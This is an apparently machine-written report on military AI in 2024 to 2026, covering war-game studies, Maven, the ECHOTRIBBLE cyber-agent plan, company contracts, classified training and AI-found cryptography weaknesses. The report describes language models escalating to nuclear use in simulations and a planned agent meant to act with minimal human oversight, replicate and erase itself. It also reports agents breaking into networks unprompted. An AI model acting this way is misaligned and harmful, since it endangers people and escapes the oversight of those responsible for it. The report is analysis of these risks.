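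The fighter's attack on the radar illustrates a different danger, because each side's equipment was reacting to the other's. The radar tracked the aircraft, the pilot read this as a threat, and his response put the battery in danger. People still made some of the decisions, which took seconds or minutes, but two autonomous systems could go through many such rounds before anyone noticed. Similarly, on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and prices collapsed within minutes. An automatic five-second halt in one important market helped to stop the fall, but two armies at war have no exchange that can impose a halt on both.

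The 2023 directive would probably exempt Patriot from senior review today, because it is a supervised system for defending troops and bases against sudden missile attacks. The exemption makes sense if the main worry is a machine that searches for people to attack, but it also excuses from that review the type of weapon with the best-documented record of killing its own side.

### Language models in war games

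Newer military AI is more likely to advise a commander than to control a missile battery. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models might behave in that role. In each run, copies of one model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to launching nuclear weapons. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the further training used to make a model a safe assistant.

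Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through an imagined crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models made many of the same broad choices as the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and their answers changed considerably when the scenario changed.

In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although some reduced the violence for a time. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and became much more aggressive in games with a known final turn.

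These figures do not measure the chance that an AI adviser would start a nuclear war. The models may have treated the exercises as fiction, the researchers had included nuclear weapons among the options, and newer models have since replaced all of those they tested. The effect of the deadline is more troubling than the 95% figure. A tester who tried only open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 cautious, and a military planner could easily add a deadline without thinking of it as a safety decision.

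### Maven in the war with Iran

By the time the United States went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, Maven had grown from a tool for labelling drone video into a system that collects intelligence, proposes targets and helps staff plan attacks. The Washington Post reported that Maven, using Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon, partly over fully autonomous weapons. The head of US forces in the region confirmed that they were using AI tools to sort data, and said that people made the final decisions on what to attack.

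On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon announced an investigation. In March, American newspapers reported preliminary findings that US forces had hit the school by mistake, using old intelligence that still showed the building as part of the base.

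American forces are known to have used AI in the war, but it is only alleged that AI chose the school or had any part in the error. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped select the target, and no public evidence shows that it had. If the reported cause is right, a person working from the same outdated record could have made the same mistake.

AI could still have contributed without choosing the target. The US military said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of these attacks beforehand, so they had more than 86 seconds to check each one. But software that proposes targets faster than people can check them tends to weaken the checks unless commanders slow down or add staff. An investigator would need Maven's records, which are secret, to find out whether this happened at Minab.

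The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions. But the new principles for choosing targets that it approved in April 2026 envisage systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and add that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. They also warn against relying too heavily on AI. The principles are unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published them, and the latest public version dates from 2018.

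None of this makes Maven an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, provided that people actually choose the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the rules closer to where the decisions are made. An officer in the loop who approves a machine's suggestions all day may not be exercising much judgement.

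### ECHOTRIBBLE

The Army is also seeking AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) to attack computer networks. Sam Biddle of The Intercept revealed the plan, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, in October 2026, using documents that the Army had circulated to possible contractors. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), a public notice in July had already asked companies for ideas, and the project's web page specified that the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight".

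Taken together, the documents for contractors describe how the agent might work:

1. An operator gives the agent conditions that determine what it may attack and where, and someone loads it onto a laptop.
2. The agent searches the network for other possible targets by itself.
3. It makes copies of itself adapted to the devices it finds. A presentation in June gave the example of an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.
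4. It disables or deletes its target, then erases itself, ideally before anyone notices.

The agent should send as few messages back to the Army as possible. It should also work on networks with no outside connection, where an operator could not supervise it.

This seems to conflict with what the Army says about its current agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported that on 12 October Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said all the agents' work still had a human in the loop. His staff planned to let agents do more alone as the agents proved reliable. Both accounts can be true, because ECHOTRIBBLE is at an early stage and it is not publicly known whether a working version exists.

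Experts who spoke to Biddle worried about what the agent might damage on the way to its target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, gave the example of an American water utility that an enemy was using to launch attacks. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* also quotes William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who said that public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that a young Marine uses to decide not to shoot. The worry has some basis, since Help Net Security noted that agents with no instructions to attack anything had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face and into Australian government computers.

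The computer worm Stuxnet sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its designers limited the damage by making it act only on equipment that matched the Iranian plant, but it spread to many thousands of other computers, which is how outsiders discovered it. An agent that chooses its own route and methods would be harder to limit in that way.

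Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber weapons, so none of this is subject to the directive's senior review. Other laws and military orders still apply to cyber weapons.

### What secrecy adds

Secrecy makes it harder to learn from failures like these. Suppose Ruth Halloran's colleagues find that their sonar model mistakes a certain fishing boat for a submarine. Another team, building an underwater drone in a separate compartment, may be using a model with the same fault. Need-to-know rules would stop Halloran from warning that team, and she might not know it exists. Similar rules nearly caused a fatal accident at Oak Ridge in 1944.

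Sharing test results is possible when officials insist on it. In September 2026 Hegseth ordered the services to reuse one another's test results for weapons against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The same order told officials to finish legal reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. Sharing would be much harder among programmes that may not acknowledge each other. It also doesn't ensure that known faults are fixed. Many people knew about the fault in Patriot's identification equipment before 2003, and the Army still went to war with it.

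Secrecy also limits testing. For years the F-117 flew only at night and could not train by day with other units. Pilots can work around that, but an autonomous weapon that is never tested alongside the rest of its own air force has not been tested in the conditions in which Patriot failed. Its testers also cannot obtain the enemy's secret systems and have to guess how they behave, so the first real test of how the two sides' systems interact may come in battle.

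Even in Pentagon programmes open to auditors, monitoring is limited. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers the GAO's October 2026 findings from a survey of officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from six projects had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor theirs continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that helps teams follow the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

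Waivers are a particular problem because outsiders cannot tell whether a weapon needed no review or the Deputy Secretary waived the review. The public would hear nothing in either case, though members of Congress with access to the programme could ask.

Rival states also have to guess what an American system can do. If they overestimate it, they may rush out one of their own with less testing, or give it more freedom to act so that it can keep up. If they underestimate it, they may take a risk they would otherwise have avoided. Governments sometimes reveal a weapon to deter others, but showing that an autonomous system works may also reveal how to fool it. A more general system could add the danger that its goals differ from its builders'.

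### The case for autonomy

The military's best argument for autonomy is speed. No crew could track and intercept a large salvo of ballistic missiles by hand, and Patriot's automation probably saved many lives in 2003. The argument is weaker for attacks on buildings or decisions about a whole campaign, where commanders often have hours or days. In those cases the need for speed comes partly from the other side's automation, so both sides would have a reason to agree on limits if they could trust each other to keep them.

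The second reason is jamming, which the war in Ukraine has made hard to dismiss. A remotely controlled drone is useless once it loses its signal, so both sides have added software that guides the drone through the last part of its flight. A 2025 CSIS study estimated that this guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Those figures are rough and come partly from people who sell drones. They show that a drone benefits from being able to finish an attack alone. The operators of these semi-autonomous weapons usually choose the target first, so the figures don't measure how well a drone can choose one itself.

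The claim that machines would make fewer mistakes has the least support. It is plausible, because software does not get tired, frightened or angry and can check far more information than a person. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic comparison with public maps could flag a suspicious target for a person to examine. If outdated intelligence did cause the strike at Minab, such a check might have saved the school. But software could run that check and prompt an officer to look again without any autonomous weapon. Showing that autonomous weapons make fewer errors would require comparing them with human crews in the same realistic conditions and publishing the results, which no military has done.

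### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They later asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war and regulating the rest. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a binding text.

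UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding, but the votes show where governments stand. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on lethal autonomous weapons, with Russia among those against. A year later the United States also voted against a similar resolution. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called these weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a ban. As of December 2026, no treaty in force specifically restricts them.

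A ban would be even harder to verify than the one on biological weapons. The directive says that a single weapon can have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and the difference between them can be a few lines of code. An inspector could find that a drone in its hangar waits for an operator to choose each target, but would have no way of knowing what software it will carry in a war.

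## Company AI models on classified networks, 2024–2026

The AI models that American officers use for secret work come mostly from companies that sell similar models to the public. By the end of 2026 the Pentagon had several such suppliers, special versions of some of their models, and a plan to train others on secret documents. It also relied on the companies to tell it what AI would soon be able to do. In December 2026 two of the companies confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

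### From one supplier to several

Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in May 2024, although the agencies had not yet approved it for general use. That November, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude on a network approved for material up to Secret. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a military-tuned model (one trained further for defence or intelligence work). Anthropic said Claude Gov refused less often than ordinary Claude when given classified material.

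In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Each was worth up to $200 million, which at roughly $30,000 a chip would buy fewer than 7,000 H100s, about a fifth of the number in the training run estimated earlier. The Pentagon was paying the companies to adapt models they already had.

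In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened GenAI.mil, a website where about three million military and civilian staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model available. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. He told officials to field new models within 30 days of their public release and to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days.

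The 30-day goal proved hard to meet. OpenAI agreed in February to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, but staff could not use it there until 31 August, when xAI's Grok also arrived (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The wait was due to months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

### The dispute with Anthropic

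In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating a follow-up contract for Claude on classified networks. They disagreed most over the phrase "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI signed a contract for classified networks the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that let him bar its products from defence contracts.

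Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current law leaves loopholes for mass surveillance, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. For example, an agency can buy commercial data about people's movements and purchases, and could legally use an AI model to combine it. Anthropic also considered current models too unreliable to run weapons with no human involved.

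The Pentagon answered that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. It accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, which the company disputed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Officials also feared that people would die if a model refused instructions in the middle of an operation.

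They gave the courts two pieces of evidence, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

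A company's terms of use limit an army only if the company finds out about a breach and objects, which is unlikely on a network it can't see. A refusal is behaviour the model learned in training, so it remains when the weights are copied to such a network. Removing it usually takes further training, not just a change to the contract.

On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under one of the two laws, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 against Anthropic under the other law, which covers what "any person" might do. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without being hostile, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice. By mid-November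 Anthropic had challenged this ruling, but the exclusion still stood.

The appeals court's reasoning could apply to any company's model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once the military was running it, but the majority decided that Anthropic's training methods could still constrain military operations, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. A military can depend on choices a company made months earlier even when it runs the company's model on its own isolated computers.

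On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with other suppliers for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said safeguards were negotiable with each company. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), one agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

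That is close to one of the things Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI also says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the contract "80% safety theater", and Biddle concluded that its wording allows any use the government considers legal. Much of the text is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

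The companies may not know what the military does with their models. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, saying harmful uses could happen without the employees' knowledge. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US military had used the company's tools in the strike that hit the school at Minab, he said he did not know.

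Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Claude. It had switched Maven months earlier and planned to finish by the end of the month. He said relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake because the leading company could change from month to month. He also said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had an obvious reason to say so. Two officials with access to GenAI.mil gave Vincent mixed reviews of the platform. One used it for as much work as possible, while the other still got far more done with Claude at home.

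### Inside the contracts

The contract papers published in September with The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describe companies doing more than selling software. Under the July 2025 contracts, the Pentagon can give the companies test data based on its own tasks and brief them on its missions and the threats it faces. In return, the companies brief officials on how well their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop. Staff from all four companies also take part in simulated crises with the Pentagon. Google agreed to report on how America's adversaries use AI.

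The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of models they had not yet released, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". This is some evidence that the companies are ahead of the Pentagon, which would have less need for such forecasts if it had a much better model of its own. However, the officials who wrote the contracts might not have known about a secret model.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Khlaaf thinks their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and stressed dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned in March 2026 that industry leaders were taking a greater role in testing and overseeing technologies they profit from.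 The Pentagon could pay independent experts to check the forecasts, but the experts would need access to the unreleased models.

OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February lets the company place its engineers with military units, including the commands that run wars. The government blacked out the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

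The request for a model with "minimal refusal rates" comes from an earlier amendment to OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003. The amendment describes "OpenAI Mission Models", which OpenAI would test and refine for national security work. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

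Biddle found reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that they had agreed to an amendment with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, then withdrew that within hours of The Intercept contacting OpenAI. The lawyer later promised the correct version but gave no date. The passage about Mission Models is blacked out in the 27 February contract. OpenAI acknowledges that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refused, but the public record does not establish whether OpenAI ever agreed.

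It is also unclear how many safeguards the Pentagon wanted to remove. The ordinary ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes, and an analyst who studies enemy explosives needs a model that will discuss them. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. The papers do not list the requests the model should accept, so the phrase could mean anything from a few sensible exceptions to help with almost any order.

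### Reading a secret and learning it

A model on a classified network can use a secret document without being trained on it. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which works roughly like this:

1. Software cuts the documents into short passages and stores each one with a label showing who may read it.
2. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches only the passages that she is allowed to see, and picks out the most relevant.
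3. It puts those passages in front of her question and gives the whole text to the model.
4. The model answers. Its weights have not changed, so it knows nothing about the passages when the next person asks a question.

The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* compares this to a secure room that the model enters only when it needs a document. The conversation must also be kept secret, but the Pentagon can store or delete it like any other file.

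In symbols, the model draws its answer from the probabilities

P(answer | question, *D*; *θ*)

where *D* stands for the retrieved passages and *θ* for the weights. If the software leaves out *D*, the secret information is gone. Training changes the weights themselves, in a long series of small steps:

*θ*_new = *θ*_old − *η* × ∇*L*

Here *L* measures how badly the model predicts the secret documents, ∇*L* shows how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and *η* sets the step size. After thousands of steps, the documents have shaped the model for everyone who uses the new weights, whether or not they are allowed to read the documents.

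A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, but training can draw on millions of documents. Training can also teach skills that are hard to convey in text, such as recognising a submarine by its sound. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* points out that a model trained on classified records could give better answers about situations that resemble past events the public never heard of.

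The Pentagon's plan to train copies of models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI on classified material became public in March 2026. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials intended to train the models first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to find out how much the training helped. According to The Decoder, earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

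The Pentagon does not appear to have announced since then whether the classified training has begun. The training could begin without an announcement, because the companies have already delivered their models and the work would take place inside secure buildings.

### Two analysts and one set of weights

Suppose two analysts, Nadia Brandt and Owen Reyes, both hold Top Secret clearances. Brandt reads reports from a spy in a foreign shipyard, while Reyes studies sonar recordings of the submarines built there. They work in different compartments, and neither has a need-to-know for the other's files. The Pentagon trains one model on both sets of files and gives it to both analysts.

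Reyes cannot tell from the recordings alone why one submarine has become noisier this year, so he asks the model. It answers that a propeller blade cracked in March, during a test that four people attended. The answer doesn't name the spy or quote a report, so software that searches answers for secret names would not block it. But Reyes now knows that one of those four people is probably talking to the Americans. If a foreign agent obtained the answer, the shipyard could narrow its search for the spy to those four people.

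Even a short answer can reveal secret information. Suppose Reyes asks which of five ports the submarine will use for repairs. A model with no inside information would give each port a probability of about 20%. If this model gives one port 95%, Reyes can tell that it has learned something he is not supposed to know.

According to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI research centre in Washington, similarly warned that a model trained under the Pentagon's plan might reveal an agent's name to military users without the right clearance. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* notes that a leak to the internet is less likely because the classified systems aren't connected to it. Need-to-know rules are also meant to protect secrets from insiders, any of whom might be a spy, as Klaus Fuchs was at Los Alamos.

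Officials can lock Brandt's filing cabinet and leave Reyes's open, but they can't close off part of a trained model's knowledge in the same way. What the model learned from the shipyard reports is spread across a huge number of weights that also help it write English and recognise submarines. Researchers have methods for making a model forget particular facts, but the facts often come back when someone rephrases the question.

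The company or the Pentagon could train the model to refuse questions about other compartments. Such training works most of the time, but a busy network needs it to work almost always. If the model wrongly reveals something in one answer out of 100,000, and its users ask 1,000 questions a day, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^365,000 ≈ 97%

The Pentagon also wants a model that almost never refuses its users but always refuses to tell them about compartments they don't have access to, and these two requirements would be in tension.

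The safest remedy is to treat the model as being as secret as all its training data combined, so that only people with access to all of that data may use it. In the example, the director above Brandt and Reyes might qualify, but the two analysts, who know the subject best, could not use the model.

Another remedy is to train a separate model for each compartment. Brandt's model would be trained on the shipyard files and Reyes's on the sonar recordings, but the director would need a third model trained on both. Ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of access. Far fewer would exist in practice, but the Pentagon would have to train and test a model for each one, and repeat the work whenever a company released a better base model. It could save money with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, often less than 1% of the model's size. The software would load the sonar adapter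 for Reyes and the shipyard adapter for Brandt. But loading both adapters for the director would not give the same result as training on both sets of files together.

The remaining option is to keep the most sensitive documents out of training and rely on retrieval with access filters. This fits the need-to-know principle best, because the software checks each person's permissions before giving the model any documents. But the filter is only as reliable as the documents' labels, and the Pentagon admits that it often classifies documents wrongly. The model would also lack any skills it could have gained from training on the documents.

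A single model is attractive largely because it might find a connection that no analyst is in a position to see, and separate models and filters both lose much of that advantage. In the example, nobody would learn that the noise in the recordings confirms the spy's report. Emily Harding of CSIS calls this a Catch-22, because too much data is a security risk and too little makes the tools less useful. The most sensible compromise is probably to train on material that a large group may already see and retrieve the rest. Officials would still have to decide which secrets thousands of people can safely share.

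### The December 2026 discoveries

In December 2026 it emerged that Anthropic and OpenAI had, with the US government's help, kept secret their discovery of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), saying they had found the weaknesses "in recent months", reported them promptly to the government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

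The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. It wanted them to confine the work to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises a German report.

The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices issued a joint statement. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the systems. The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer codes designed to resist quantum computers. Spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the code,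 so a delay could expose messages sent today.

The NSA also told those operators to find and remove several encryption methods not approved for government use. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that some of these methods are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies, and that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken them. The agency suggested larger versions of established codes, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for equipment that cannot be upgraded yet.

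Many people confused these discoveries with another one. On 30 November, two days before the warning, Anthropic had published papers on lattice cryptography, which protects messages using hard problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An unreleased Claude model had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers judged that the attack would need far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical, according to Sabin (2026) in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*.

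When the warning came out, outsiders could not be sure which discovery it referred to. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked it to the lattice papers. But the NSA was telling people to adopt the standards those papers examined, which would have been odd advice if the papers had prompted the warning. The companies confirmed on 5 December that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

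The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The two companies now plan to move their own systems to the newer codes in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. This suggests they take the weaknesses seriously, though they agree there is no immediate danger.

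The table shows how much of the secret was still hidden on 6 December.

| | The public | Congress | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the weaknesses exist | Open since 2 December | Open since 2 December; any earlier briefings are secret | Open since 2 December, barring an earlier leak |
| What an attacker could do with them | Hidden, except that there is no immediate and widespread threat | Not publicly known | Hidden, but the NSA's list of methods to remove may narrow the guesses |
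| How the attacks work | Hidden | Not publicly known | Hidden, unless their own researchers or models find the same thing |
| Whether the US government uses them | Hidden | Not publicly known | Hidden |

The government learned of the weaknesses from the private companies that discovered them. In the 1970s, by contrast, GCHQ invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret while academics rediscovered it. The NSA might already have known about these weaknesses, as it may have known about differential cryptanalysis before IBM did. Its request for a pause does not show whether it knew, because an agency would want an attack kept quiet whether or not it already knew about it.

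Secrecy also seems to depend on the companies' cooperation, because officials cannot classify a company's own discovery unless the government gains control of it. As far as is publicly known, the NSA requested the pause but did not order it. The companies themselves decided to restrict access to the findings and withhold their methods. But they also argued, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) presents this as a sign that the companies were still running such tests.

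The NSA's influence may go beyond this request. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described the arrangement as in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". According to a Turkish summary of that article, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, the agency examines unreleased models more extensively than the public knew and has sometimes slowed their development. Google was also among the companies it asked to pause. The companies reportedly told officials that they had not broken current encryption but might be close to doing so with enough compute. These details come from one news report, and it is not known which companies agreed to pause.

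The length of the secret lead is unknown, because the companies will not say exactly when they made the discoveries and nobody has published the methods. The public got a warning much sooner than it did with differential cryptanalysis, which stayed secret for about 16 years. But without a full account, a bank can start replacing its older codes but cannot tell which to replace first.

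## How a secret programme could produce a capable AI from here

A military could secretly acquire a powerful AI system in three ways. It could retrain a company's model on secret data and find abilities that the public version lacks. It could reserve a company's new model for the state before the company releases it. Or it could gather chips and researchers and train a model from scratch. No public evidence shows that anyone has got ahead of the companies in any of these ways, but the US government has taken steps that would make each one easier.

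### Retraining a company's model

Ruth Halloran's invented sonar programme could stumble on a secret ability like this:

1. A company delivers a copy of its model's weights to a classified network under an ordinary contract.
2. Halloran's team trains the copy on sonar recordings that no company has.
3. The team trains it to refuse less, connects it to navy software and lets it work for hours on a question that a paying customer's copy would answer in minutes.
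4. Testers give it tasks that no company would think of setting. They expect it to identify submarines, and discover that it can also predict where each one will go next.

The team might find new abilities even without the sonar recordings, because a company rarely discovers everything its model can do. Safeguards can also hide abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, but it lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Someone who had used only Fable could have underestimated what the model could do.

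Halloran's superiors would need no new legal powers. The government controls the retrained copy, so officials can classify the copy's capabilities and put the work in a special access programme. The White House memorandum of June 2026 lets agencies customise commercial models themselves when ordinary commercial products are unsuitable. In it, President Trump also told defence and intelligence agencies to start exchanging models and data between secure networks, so one programme's discovery could reach others.

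Perhaps a few dozen people would have to know about the system: the team, its security officers, the officials above them and any members of Congress with access. The company would know it had delivered a model but not how capable it had become, and the public might see a contract announcement.

The Pentagon has gone further down this route than any other, with Claude Gov, OpenAI's planned Mission Models and the plan to train models on classified data. But a retrained model gets most of its general ability from the company's original. Training it on more sonar recordings won't make it much better at physics, and within months the company may be selling a model that is better at nearly everything except work on submarines. The programme would probably lead only in a narrow area, though that lead could last for years if nobody outside has the data or any reason to look.

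### Reserving a model before release

Companies already keep some models from the public by choice. From April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos and OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved partners because both models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026).

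Officials were alarmed. On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order giving the government 90 days to review new models. He called off the signing hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him that the delay would help China (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*).

On 2 June he signed a weaker version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under this order, the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to other partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create a licensing system.

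Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a stronger power to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

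The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the Commerce Department was probably relying on its export rules. These rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can apply them to a single company immediately by sending a letter, without public consultation. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review questioned whether access to a model counts as an export under those rules. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July a Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

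Two weeks after the order, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list. It also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again, according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The block on Fable 5 was also temporary.

The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners before its public launch. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). In September officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

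These are the closest real steps to reserving a model for the state, but the restricted models were not secret. Anthropic announced its order the same day, and OpenAI explained its delay in a blog post. Export controls limit who may use a model, but they don't hide its existence or give the government a copy.

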